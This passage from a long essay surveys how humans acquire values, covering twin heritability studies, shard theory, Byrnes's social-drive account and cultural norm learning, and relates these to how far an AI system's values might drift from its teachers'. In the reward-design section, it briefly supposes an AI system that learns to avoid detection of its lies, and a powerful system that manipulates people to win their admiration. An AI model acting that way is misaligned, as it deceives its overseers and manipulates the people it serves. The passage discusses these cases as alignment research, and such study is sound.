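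With several hundred infants in the climber group, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The result therefore rules out both the original 93% and the two-thirds from the meta-analysis, at least for this version of the experiment. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that the first finding was an accident of small samples and that it persisted because journals publish successes more readily than failures. Those who still believe in early social evaluation can point out that the infants watched films instead of a live puppet show, and that the analysis left out 451 of those tested. They can also point to experiments with other scenes, such as one puppet helping another to open a box. The project concluded that the preference in the hill scene is weaker or appears later than earlier work suggested, or does not exist.

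The sceptics have the better case on the hill experiment, which was the most famous evidence for inborn moral evaluation. The failed replication is weaker evidence against nativism in general, because an inborn tendency can emerge after six months of age, as puberty emerges years after birth. A successful replication would also have shown less than people often assume, since an infant may reach for a helpful character because it would be useful to have around.

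### How twin studies divide up differences

Twin studies instead examine why adults or older children differ. *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour* (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical design, which compares how alike identical twins are with how alike fraternal twins are. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home with a sibling of the same age, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

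The calculation splits the variance of a trait, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average, into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genetic differences, also called heritability. C is the part due to surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, such as a shared upbringing. E is everything that makes them different, including separate friends, illnesses, chance and errors in the measurement. The expected correlations are

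r(identical) = A + C and r(fraternal) = ½A + C.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves half of A, so

A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)), C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical), E = 1 − r(identical).

Suppose that researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and the answers correlate at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Then genetic differences account for 40% of the variance (A = 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40), shared upbringing for none (C = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0), and individual experience and measurement error for 60% (E = 0.60). Small changes in the correlations make a large difference to these estimates. If the fraternal correlation had been 0.30, the same formulas would give 20% to genes and 20% to shared upbringing.

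Real figures can come very close to this example. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, used questionnaires from 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and from their parents. Respondents rated how similar they were to the person described in each item, such as someone who always looks for adventures. On a scale between openness to change and conservation of the existing order, the correlation was 0.40 for identical twins, 0.17 for same-sex fraternal twins and 0.22 for opposite-sex fraternal twins. The full model attributed 41% of the variance to genes and 59% to individual experience and error. With 138 identical and about 260 fraternal pairs, the simple formula alone would have a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points on the genetic share. Including the parents makes the estimate firmer, but 41% is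 still not exact.

The genetic contribution varied widely between values. Genes accounted for 47% of the variance in how much children valued achievement, 40% for benevolence, 12% for pleasure and none for security. Across the eight values, genes accounted for an average of 26%, and individual experience and error for 65%. After correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires, Kandler and colleagues put these averages at 37% and 50%.

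Kandler and colleagues also had data from the parents, so they could estimate how much parents influence children's priorities apart from passing on genes. This influence explained about 1% of the variance on average. Surroundings that twins shared for other reasons, possibly including friends and school, explained another 7%. The small parental influence is surprising given the candy experiment, but that experiment showed only an immediate effect on one act, whereas the questionnaires asked about priorities that years of family life might have shaped. Parents may also affect two siblings differently, which the calculation counts as individual experience. And if nearly all parents teach that kindness matters more than power, their teaching will raise the average importance of kindness without creating differences between families. The researchers found signs of such common teaching, since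 parents and children both ranked benevolence near the top and power at the bottom.

Other samples also suggest some genetic influence. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all published twin studies of human values. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. Heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range leaves out estimates too small to be statistically significant, so its lower end makes values look more heritable than they are. Shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes, and individual environment contributed to every value. Genetic effects seem to appear early. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, found them for several groups of values in 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins.

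The method assumes that the surroundings of identical twins are no more alike than those of fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Critics have long disputed this. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more similarly because they look the same, and this makes their values more similar, the formula will count the effect as genetic. The same happens when a child's temperament provokes a certain kind of treatment. A naturally cautious child may get more warnings, and so come to value security partly because of what adults said. There is an opposite error when the twins' parents resemble each other in the trait. This makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, so the simple formula overestimates the effect of a shared home.

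*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains a further problem with evidence from family resemblance. If children pick up, on average, half of each parent's cultural traits, relatives can resemble each other exactly as they would through genetic inheritance. Researchers then need data on separated families, such as adopted children, to tell the two apart. These objections make the exact percentages doubtful. But the effects they describe would have to be very large to remove the genetic contribution altogether, because all of identical twins' extra similarity would have to come from being treated more alike.

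### Miller's case against learning-only accounts

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings on heritability to criticise shard theory, a proposal by two AI researchers that people build their values by learning from simple inborn rewards. Miller objected that this comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. A meta-analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%. Miller cited estimates of around 40% for political values, and evidence of genetic influence on religiousness, sensitivity to injustice and vegetarianism. If vegetarianism is heritable, the six-year-olds who refuse meat in meat-eating families may differ from their siblings partly because of their genes, and not only because of how they applied what they had learned about suffering.

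Miller's other main argument is that genes' influence on several traits grows with age. If genes only set up a few basic drives before birth and experience did the rest, that influence should fade as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. One study of children between 2 and 7 found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose while the effect of the shared home fell.

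Learning could produce the same pattern. Imagine a child whose inherited temperament would make strict authority appealing, but whose family and school never defend it. As an adult, the same person chooses friends, books and jobs more freely, comes across arguments for strict authority and finds them attractive. Genes would then predict the person's politics better at 30 than at 10, although the person learned every political opinion from somebody else. One of the theory's authors replied to Miller along similar lines, guessing that genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait and saying that the theory was about how they do so.

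Miller's evidence therefore rules out the kind of learning-only account in which people start out the same and differ only because of the examples they meet. People could still learn nearly all of their specific values but start with different temperaments. Nichols, Railton and Kleiman-Weiner could all accept such differences, since each already assumes that children have some inborn capacities.

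### Heritable does not mean inborn

Heritability concerns only the differences between people in a particular population. Genes direct the growth of feet, but the number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because almost everyone is born with two and most people who have fewer lost them through accidents or illness. Similarly, concern for one's own children could be inborn in everyone and show no heritability. The heritability estimate of zero for security among the German twins therefore does not show that children learn to want safety.

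Heritability also doesn't show that a value is inborn. Playing basketball is probably heritable, because tall people are more likely to take it up and height is heritable. But no one is born with a desire to play basketball, and in a country without the game, the heritability of playing it would be undefined. A heritable preference for tradition might work similarly. Some children may inherit a dislike of novelty and learn from their community which traditions to defend.

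Heritability also depends on the environment. If every family in a country raised its children the same way, differences in upbringing would disappear and genes would account for more of the remaining variance, even though their effects had not changed. A twin study within one country also reveals almost nothing about the effect of living there rather than elsewhere. The German families came from two states and were overwhelmingly middle class, so the 1% estimate for parental influence is weak evidence of how an upbringing in rural India would have changed the children.

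Twin studies and the argument about moral grammar are less related than they seem. Mikhail and Hauser claim that people share a common moral structure, and studying differences between people reveals little about whether that is true. Miller's evidence is about those differences, and it would be just as strong if the common structure were entirely learned.

### What inheritance does to Grace's second step

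Grace's second step uses the differences between people to estimate how far an AI system's values would drift from those of its teachers. This requires that those differences come from learning, and some evidently do not. If two sisters see the same examples and one cares more about tradition because of her temperament, neither has necessarily misread the examples. They began with different priors or found different things rewarding. Counting genetic variation as learning error makes human learning look less accurate than it is.

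The worked case, in which genes account for 40% of the variance, gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Typical distances between people grow with the square root of the variance, so removing the genetic part would shrink them to about 77% of their measured size (√0.60 ≈ 0.77). Part of the remaining variance is measurement error. If that error makes up 30 of the remaining 60 percentage points, roughly in line with the reliability of the questionnaires Kandler and colleagues used, individual experience alone would produce distances about 55% as large as the measured ones (√0.30 ≈ 0.55). Even 55% may overstate the learning error, because two people can learn accurately from different examples.

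Inherited traits that all people share have the opposite effect. If all children start with similar feelings for others, or with the same sense of what counts as a side effect, their values will stay closer together than the examples alone would keep them. An AI system without this common start could end up much further from its teachers than any child does, and researchers could not foresee this from measurements of how people differ. Miller suggests that a system learning one person's values could use those of close relatives as its prior. That might help it predict how the person differs from others, but it would not supply the starting point that all people share.

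## The view that values grow out of reward and social feeling

Each account of learning from examples had to add something that makes a child care about what it learns, such as attachment or empathy. Another family of theories starts with these sources of caring. They hold that watching other people teaches a child how the world works, but changes the child's values only if something about the experience feels good or bad. Two children who saw the same examples but had different inborn rewards would therefore grow up with different values. The theories disagree about how many inborn rewards there are and how far those rewards concern other people.

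### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the proposal that Miller criticised in *Shard Theory*. They assume that the cortex, which does most of the brain's thinking, starts with almost no knowledge, and that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will see, hear and feel next. The brain also learns by reinforcement, meaning that thoughts and actions that came just before a reward become more likely in similar situations. The rewards come from simple circuits that genes can build in advance, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue. Pope accepted on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that genes lay out the structure of the cortex and specify some other circuits exactly, but he thought the layout contains little information about behaviour.

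CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as its example. A four-year-old walks over to another child and tells a joke, and the other child smiles. Seeing the smile triggers a reward. The brain credits the thoughts that led up to it, such as the ideas of going over and telling the joke, and strengthens them. After many such encounters, the sight of the friend is enough to make the child think of going over and prefer plans that involve staying. Pope and Turner call this kind of influence a shard. A shard affects decisions only in certain situations, and they think a person's values consist of a great many shards.

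At first the friendship shard is little more than a habit. As the child learns more about the world, the shard can also shape plans, and the child may ask a parent to phone the friend's house. Often several shards are active at once and favour different plans. At the supermarket entrance, a person's wish to stay healthy may be stronger than their desire for sweets, so they avoid the sweets aisle, where the desire would be stronger. The theory would also explain why many people are kind to everyone they meet but seldom think about people far away.

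On this view, a generous parent shows a child how to share, but the child comes to value sharing through the smiles and thanks that follow. This fits the gap between knowing and sharing in the Boston sticker experiment. It fits less well with the tea-party experiment, where three-year-olds followed a convention before receiving any reward. In the critique *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that shard theory resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to associate a situation with a reward, but leaves out top-down influences on learning, such as what a person already believes. Such influences could make values less tied to the situations in which people first learned them.

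### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had earlier proposed a definition of values that also starts from reinforcement learning. A reward is a signal at a particular moment, while the value of a situation s is the total reward the learner can expect from then on:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Learners can estimate V by adjusting it a little after each step:

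V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and α is the speed of learning. Suppose a child always gets to play after a friend rings the doorbell, and play brings a reward of 1. If α is 0.5, γ is 1 and both values start at zero, the value of playing rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three visits. The value of the doorbell is 0 after the first visit, 0.25 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The child now welcomes the bell, even though it has never brought a reward by itself.

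Sotala suggests that human values are concepts abstracted from situations in which a person was rewarded, so that the concepts come to seem good for their own sake. For the child, "friendship" would group doorbells, jokes and shared lunches. The brain might record how good or bad a concept is partly through the feeling attached to it. In one study Sotala cites, the feelings high-school students associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in them. Feelings also spread from one situation to those that lead to it, as values do in the formula. Someone who turns down trips to the zoo because they fear snakes may eventually become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest a trip.

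This definition separates values from choices. In one test, children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. Their choices, like those of someone with an addiction, are a poor guide to what they value. Sotala also distinguishes wanting something from liking it, because the two depend on different processes in the brain, and gives more weight to liking. Wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion than to a value. Sotala offers this as a conjecture, and it may leave out too much, since people can value honesty or duty even when they get no pleasure from either.

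### Byrnes's social drives

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to align a future AI built on the same principles as the brain, also thinks the cortex learns from scratch and that rewards direct it. But *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) gives a much larger role to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify dozens of drives. Byrnes thinks one circuit there produces much of human social life by making other people's feelings rewarding.

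*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether the other is thinking about that person. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that the friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to have the good opinion of friends or people one admires. The rewards reverse for enemies, so it is pleasant when they suffer and pleasant to provoke them. All four rewards are stronger when the other person seems important.

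In the friendship case, the smile now matters as a sign of how the friend feels. If the child found out that the friend had smiled only to be polite, the pleasure would fade, even though the smile had looked the same. The child would also be pleased to hear that the friend was having a good time somewhere else. These rewards have less attractive effects too, because a person can escape the discomfort of a friend's suffering by looking away or deciding that the friend is to blame, instead of by helping.

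Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people take on norms. According to *Social drives 2* (2025), people adopt the norms of those they admire, so a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. People also enjoy imagining, perhaps thousands of times a day, how they would look to those they admire, and Byrnes thinks pride consists of this. It could explain why some children in the candy experiment copied a generous parent even when hidden behind a screen. Byrnes expects the effect to be weaker when nobody can find out, but not to vanish at once, just as a person sitting on a sealed box stays nervous if there is a giant spider inside.

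A reader objected that approval could keep people punishing norm-breakers but could not have started the practice, because punishing a liar wins no approval until people understand that it shows a love of honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could begin with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse and may get angry. Everyone then learns that people get angry at what they dislike, and can use anger to show where they stand. Byrnes admits that the reply leaves one step unexplained, which is how the first sister comes to see the second as an enemy.

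In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes adds a second way that people come to take pride in something. A man may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. He may also start by loving wine, come to admire others who love it, and then imagine their approval. Byrnes traces a personal commitment to honesty to this second route, starting from a strong dislike of feeling confused. If this is right, even a reward that has nothing to do with other people can shape someone's moral values, though it does so through imagined approval.

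### How much the genome must supply

Turner argued in one of the shard theory essays that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, because each brain learns its own concept of death and forms it in an unpredictable place. The same would apply to the concept of a friend. Pope and Turner conclude that evolution shaped values mainly through a general learning process and some fairly simple nudges towards things like food and friendship. Byrnes accepts the difficulty but thinks genes can get round it by building detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, and attaching rewards to predictions that the brain learns from those detectors. Thinking about an absent friend could then trigger the same kind of reward as seeing that friend.

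Byrnes thinks such machinery is necessary because people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward. In the doorbell example, four visits that weren't fun would reduce the value of playing from 0.875 to about 0.05. Similarly, a child might at first feel bad when someone else is hurt because it resembles being hurt themselves. But other people's injuries don't hurt the child, so without an inborn reward for sympathy the child should learn to stop minding.

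A supporter of shard theory can answer that people's values affect which rewards they experience. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they do not want to become addicted. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the same example to show that learned values can outweigh reward. A child who already values a friend may likewise avoid situations that would weaken the friendship. This explains how a value can last, but not how a child with no social rewards would have acquired it.

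Pope hopes to give AI human values by reproducing the process that forms them, rather than by describing the values and aiming for them directly. He compares this to having a painter copy a painting instead of photographing it. The photograph matches the colours better, but the painter may also reproduce the texture and smell of the paint, which nobody had thought to specify. Pope thinks people and language models are closely alike because both learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement to direct it. But the comparison holds only if the AI's training includes the rewards that matter. Even in the shard theory account of friendship, a child has to find smiles rewarding before learning to value the friend, so a learner indifferent to smiles would not come to value the friend this way, however many smiles it saw. Byrnes therefore seems right that some social reward is necessary,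 though whether it has to be as elaborate as the proposed circuit is still an open question.

### Evidence from the brain and from psychopathy

Brain imaging supports the general idea that approval is rewarding. In *Motivational Value of Feedback* (2018), participants learned how attractive other people found them, and some of this feedback raised activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards such as money. But adults have had years to learn that approval leads to good things such as help and company, so the response may not be inborn. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies.

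Animal experiments give clearer evidence that past reward is not the whole explanation. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but Sotala reports that rats deprived of salt start to want it before they have tasted it in that state. Their earlier experience of it was unpleasant, so an inborn mechanism must have changed its appeal. At least for salt, then, genes can do more than make a taste rewarding when the animal experiences it, though this does not show that they work the same way for other people's feelings.

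Psychopathy is a more relevant test because psychopaths grow up among ordinary examples and still show little concern for others. In replies to readers of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes sociopathy, the term Byrnes prefers, mainly to very weak sympathy and approval rewards. Byrnes suggests that the cause is low bodily arousal, which would weaken social rewards but leave hunger and most other drives intact. Byrnes also mentions the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal for pity. Most people dislike looking pitiful, but someone who doesn't care about admiration has no reason to avoid it.

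The evidence on what such people find rewarding is more mixed. People with more psychopathic traits report enjoying kind interactions less, which fits Byrnes's account, but they also report enjoying cruelty more. Compared with other participants, those with the most manipulative traits responded faster for social rewards than for money, so admiration may be especially attractive to some of them. Byrnes can explain part of this by attributing the pursuit of dominance to a separate drive, and he also suspects that the diagnosis covers two different groups, one of which mainly has trouble with anger. But having so many possible adjustments makes the theory hard to test.

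Psychopathy suggests that ordinary examples are not enough for every human learner. But it cannot settle the dispute with Pope and Turner, who would also expect unusual rewards to produce unusual values. It also does not isolate the effect of reward, because people with psychopathic traits may differ from others in upbringing or in how well they learn from punishment. They still have some social drives, so they reveal little about how a learner with none would turn out.

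### The same examples with different rewards

Grace's second step relies on the differences between people, but if values grow out of reward, those differences come from learners who nearly all have similar reward systems. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates how much a different reward can matter. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them, becomes extremely good at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the signs were reversed, it would become extremely good at losing, with the same rules and learning method.

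Less obvious differences could also matter. Developers who penalise an AI system for lying can penalise only the lies they detect, so the system may learn to avoid getting caught. Shame can penalise a person even for an undetected lie, because it depends on the person's own thoughts. The person and the system might learn from the same examples of honest people, and they might behave alike as long as detection is likely.

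Copying human rewards would not necessarily solve the problem. People develop in human bodies, at human speed and among others of roughly equal power, and Byrnes warns that the same drives could produce different results without those conditions. A powerful system that wanted admiration might try to change people's minds to make them admire it more. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes concludes that some kinds of pride in being honest or helpful could survive a great imbalance of power, but only with the right design, which nobody yet knows.

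These arguments apply most directly to systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. A language model that learns mainly by predicting human writing may stay closer to people because it imitates writing shaped by human rewards, and Byrnes considers today's language models much easier to align. But if Byrnes is right about psychopathy, weakening two of the usual human rewards is enough to move someone to the edge of the range of human values, and an AI system that lacked both rewards could end up far outside that range.

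## The view that values are taken over from a culture

Most children enjoy approval, but what earns it depends on where they grow up. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson treat culture as a second system of inheritance, in which practices and norms pass from person to person and some spread at the expense of others. They think evolution gave people rough guides for choosing whom to copy and a readiness to follow and enforce their community's norms, but did not fix most specific values.

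### Whom people copy

Nobody has time to test every local practice, and some tests, such as finding out which plants are poisonous, can kill. Copying is safer, but the learner still has to choose whom to copy. If most people do something, it has probably not done them much harm. If someone is unusually successful, a learner who cannot tell why may do best to copy much of what that person does. Success can be hard to judge, so people also copy those whom others watch and defer to, which is roughly what Henrich means by prestige. A young footballer may copy a famous player's religion as well as the training routine, so values that had nothing to do with the success can spread.

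Young children are selective about whom they copy. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two people, one who used tools in the usual way and one who used them oddly. Both people then built a tower, with one difference in technique, and the children were more willing to copy the conventional person. However, Heyes (2023) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that until about the age of five, children may copy high-status people only because such people are bigger, louder or already the centre of attention.

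### The arithmetic of following the majority

If 60% of a group share their food, a child who copies one member at random has a 60% chance of becoming a sharer. A conformist child would have a chance above 60%, under the definition of conformist copying in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016).

In Boyd and Richerson's model, which *Conformity in mate choice* sets out, each learner observes three people. A learner who sees all three do the same thing does it too. After seeing two sharers out of three, an unbiased learner would share with probability 2/3. Conformity raises this to 2/3 + D/3, and it lowers the probability after seeing only one sharer to 1/3 − D/3, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the bias. If a proportion p of the group share now, the proportion among the learners will be

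p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3),

which simplifies to

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when more than half the group share a practice and negative when fewer do, so the majority practice spreads. With D = 0.5, a practice held by 60% of the group rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624, or 62.4%, after one round. It reaches about 65.3% after two rounds and 97% after ten. With D = 0, it would stay at 60%.

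In a neighbouring group where 40% share the value, the proportion falls just as fast as it rose in the first group, to 37.6%, then 34.7%, and 3% after ten rounds. By then people within each group are almost uniform, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to more than 90.

Migration works against this. Suppose that after every round 5% of each group move to the other. Without conformity, the gap would shrink by a tenth each round, from 20 points to about 7 after ten rounds. With D = 0.5, the groups settle at about 87% and 13% sharers and stay there. If D is below about 0.22, the bias is too weak and the gap still disappears. Schroeder and colleagues note that societies differ sharply in generosity even though people move around a great deal. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also use such lasting differences to explain why large numbers of strangers cooperate, since groups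 with more cooperative norms could do better than their neighbours, and those norms could then spread.

The model covers only two practices. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) shows that with three or more, the popularity of each can cycle or change chaotically.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence for conformist copying is limited. Researchers usually look for an S-shaped curve, in which learners adopt common practices more often than those practices' share of the population would predict, and rare ones less often. Acerbi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents and obtained such curves without any conformity. The curves appeared when every agent copied the same five individuals, and also when all the agents preferred one practice. Some experiments do show people copying the majority disproportionately, but the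 participants could see on a screen how many others had chosen each option. Attempts to find the same bias in everyday settings have mostly failed, and children do not follow the majority when a smaller group seems to know more. The formula therefore shows only that conformity could keep cultures different. Enforcement could have the same effect even if people copied at random, because anyone who departed from the local practice would be penalized.

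### From what people do to what they ought to do

People can enforce a practice only if they treat departures from it as wrong or at least unwelcome. Infants already expect something like this. *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms* reports that 11-month-olds’ pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when others excluded an individual who behaved like them or accepted one who did not.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) invented games with made-up names to find out when children begin to correct others. In their first study, 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds learned that "daxing" meant pushing a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. An adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control tasks, the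 adult had presented both methods as equally good. The three-year-olds often objected to Max's mistake in terms of right and wrong ways to play, and seldom objected to the same action in the control tasks. The two-year-olds also protested more at the mistake than in the control tasks, but mostly by telling Max what to do.

A second study, with 24 new children of each age, checked whether they understood that a rule applies only within its game. They all learned a game with building blocks, and Max then simply built something with the blocks. The children protested more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he was not. A general dislike of his action cannot explain this, because the action was the same in both cases. But in *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) question how much a child's protest reveals about an understanding of norms. Children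 who had learned to expect one action after the word "dax" might object only because something unexpected happened.

Three-year-olds also infer rules when nobody has suggested that any exist. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. In the second, an adult pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. Some children saw the adult make a show of demonstrating the action, others saw a stranger do it deliberately at a nearby table, and the rest saw the stranger do it by accident. A puppet later moved the junk in a different way, in four trials with different objects. The children protested on average 0.94 times after the demonstration, 0.81 times after the stranger's deliberate action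 and 0.19 times after the accident. In the first experiment, which used objects from the adult's own bag, the averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38.

Most trials therefore produced no protest, perhaps because some children were shy. The difference between deliberate and accidental actions is still striking, since nothing about the junk suggested a correct use. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that young children readily turn what someone does into what everyone should do. This would help to pass on a culture, because adults would not have to explain its norms. It also means children learn some norms that no adult holds, so part of the difference between generations could come from children reading too much into examples. By the age of five, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children make up their own norms when they play a new game together.

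### When children come to resemble local adults

A child gives up nothing by following rules about junk. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, studied norms that do require giving something up. They tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter offered each pair a division of treats, and one child, the decider, aged 4 to 15, could accept or reject it. If the decider rejected it, neither child got anything. The unequal offers gave the decider one treat and the other child four in some pairs, and the reverse in the rest.

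In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that left them with less than another child, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Children came to reject offers that gave them more in only three societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and only in later childhood. Refusing less may be an early sense of fairness, but it could also be a wish not to fall behind a rival. Refusing more goes against the child's own interest and varies more between societies, so culture probably matters more for it. Blake and colleagues suggest that frequent contact with Western teachers could explain the Ugandan result, though they did not test this.

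*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) compared children with the adults around them. The study tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to city dwellers in Berlin. Each participant chose whether to keep two rewards or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous person. Before choosing, all the adults and some of the children watched a video in which a local adult said that both options were fine. About 54% of adults in Phoenix, Arizona, then shared, compared with 20% of Hadza adults and 20% of Shuar adults in Ecuador. Adults were more likely to share if they judged sharing to be the correct choice, and also if more people in their society judged it correct.

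Children's choices began to follow those of local adults at about age 8 and did so reliably from about 10. In six of the societies, other children watched a video that presented sharing as right and keeping both rewards as wrong, or the reverse. The generous message raised the odds of sharing about fourfold, and the selfish one cut them by nearly two-thirds. The generous message had a reliable effect from about age 6 or 7 in most places, and by 4 in Berlin and Phoenix. Children thus became more willing to follow a costly norm around the age when their sharing came to resemble that of local adults.

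Pune, in India, and Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, were exceptions. Older children there shared less than adults did. Adults in both places split about evenly over which choice was correct, so perhaps the children had no clear norm to learn. The oldest children in the Berlin comparison were only about 10. Silk and House, in *How to become good*, conclude that children internalise local norms, and the fact that the choice was anonymous supports this. But a child who has just heard an adult call one option wrong may choose the other because adults seem to want it. The study also tested different children at each age instead of following the same ones, and it compared only eight societies.

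Children learn which behaviour to punish in much the same way. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) describes an experiment with 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, who could punish somebody else's choice. Some first heard that it was good to punish selfish choices, and others that it was good to punish generous ones. According to ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), children in four of the six societies punished selfishness more than generosity by age 9 or 10.

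### Parents and migrants' children

If children take their values from a whole community, they should resemble their parents only partly. In 1965 the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed 1,669 American high-school seniors and many of their parents. Party loyalty correlated at 0.47 between parent and child, views on prayer in schools at about 0.3, and views on whether to allow speeches against religion at close to zero. Genes alone would produce a correlation of about half the heritability, or 0.2 for a value that is 40% heritable. Party loyalty would have to be 94% heritable to reach 0.47 this way, so families almost certainly pass it on by other means too. The weaker correlations are consistent with substantial influences outside the home.

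Children usually grow up in the same society as their parents, so it is hard to tell which of the two shaped their values. It is easier with migrants' children, whose parents come from one culture and classmates from another. In *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (2016), Alex Mesoudi, Kesson Magid and Delwar Hussain compared 286 residents of East London, including Bangladeshi immigrants, British-raised children of Bangladeshi immigrants, and people whose parents had grown up in Britain. People's individualism depended mainly on influences such as the mass media and hardly on their families. Their attachment to the group depended on both, and in this the immigrants' children fell between the immigrants and the people whose parents had grown up in Britain.

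Values seem to change at different speeds. The economists Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants in Europe support redistribution more when it has more support in their country of birth, and that this influence persists among their children. Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues studied several generations of European immigrants to the United States and found that their religious convictions and some family values moved slowly towards the American average, while their attitudes to cooperation and, in this study, redistribution moved fairly quickly.

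Studies of migrant families are not true experiments. Families who emigrate may already have differed from their neighbours, and migrants often live near one another, so their children may also hear the old norms outside the home. But moving does not change the parents' genes, so genes are unlikely to explain a large change within one generation.

### Whether norm psychology is inborn

House and colleagues think children everywhere develop an evolved psychology for learning norms and conforming to them. This is a weaker claim than Mikhail's theory of moral grammar, because in their view culture would supply all the rules. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people inherit two mechanisms for norms. One would detect local norms, and the other would store them and motivate people to comply and to punish violators.

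Heyes accepts that norms are universal, important, early to appear and often followed for their own sake, but denies that this shows an inborn mechanism. All societies face similar problems of cooperation and could have arrived at norms independently. Reading is also important, but it is too recent for an inborn mechanism to have evolved for it. The early appearance of norms does not prove much either because, as Prinz argued, children have rich evidence to learn from, including adults' emotional reactions and casual remarks. People can also learn to enjoy complying. A Victorian child who always got smiles for standing up when an adult came in might eventually enjoy standing up even when no smile followed.

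Heyes also cites evidence against a separate mechanism for norms. People confuse what is common with what is right. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who preferred another, and some said this was not allowed. If a mechanism dealt only with norms, people should not make that mistake so regularly. The brain also responds similarly to approval and to money, which suggests that ordinary reward learning is involved.

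Heyes argues instead that young children follow rules, and object when others break them, through general learning processes that many animals share. They come to like what is familiar and repeat what wins approval. The ability to think about rules as rules develops later, through years of hearing people say what is allowed and why. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that each new generation learns from its culture, much as children learn to read.

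House and colleagues found similar development in six societies, which fits both views because adults in all six comment on how children behave. Heyes argues persuasively that the usual arguments for an inborn mechanism are incomplete, but her alternative still needs direct tests. It also includes some inherited traits, since Heyes thinks evolution made people more attentive to faces and voices and more sensitive to social rewards than their ancestors were. Her account assumes much less inborn structure than the circuit Byrnes describes, but both accounts require that children find other people's reactions rewarding.

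### From human norms to appropriate AI

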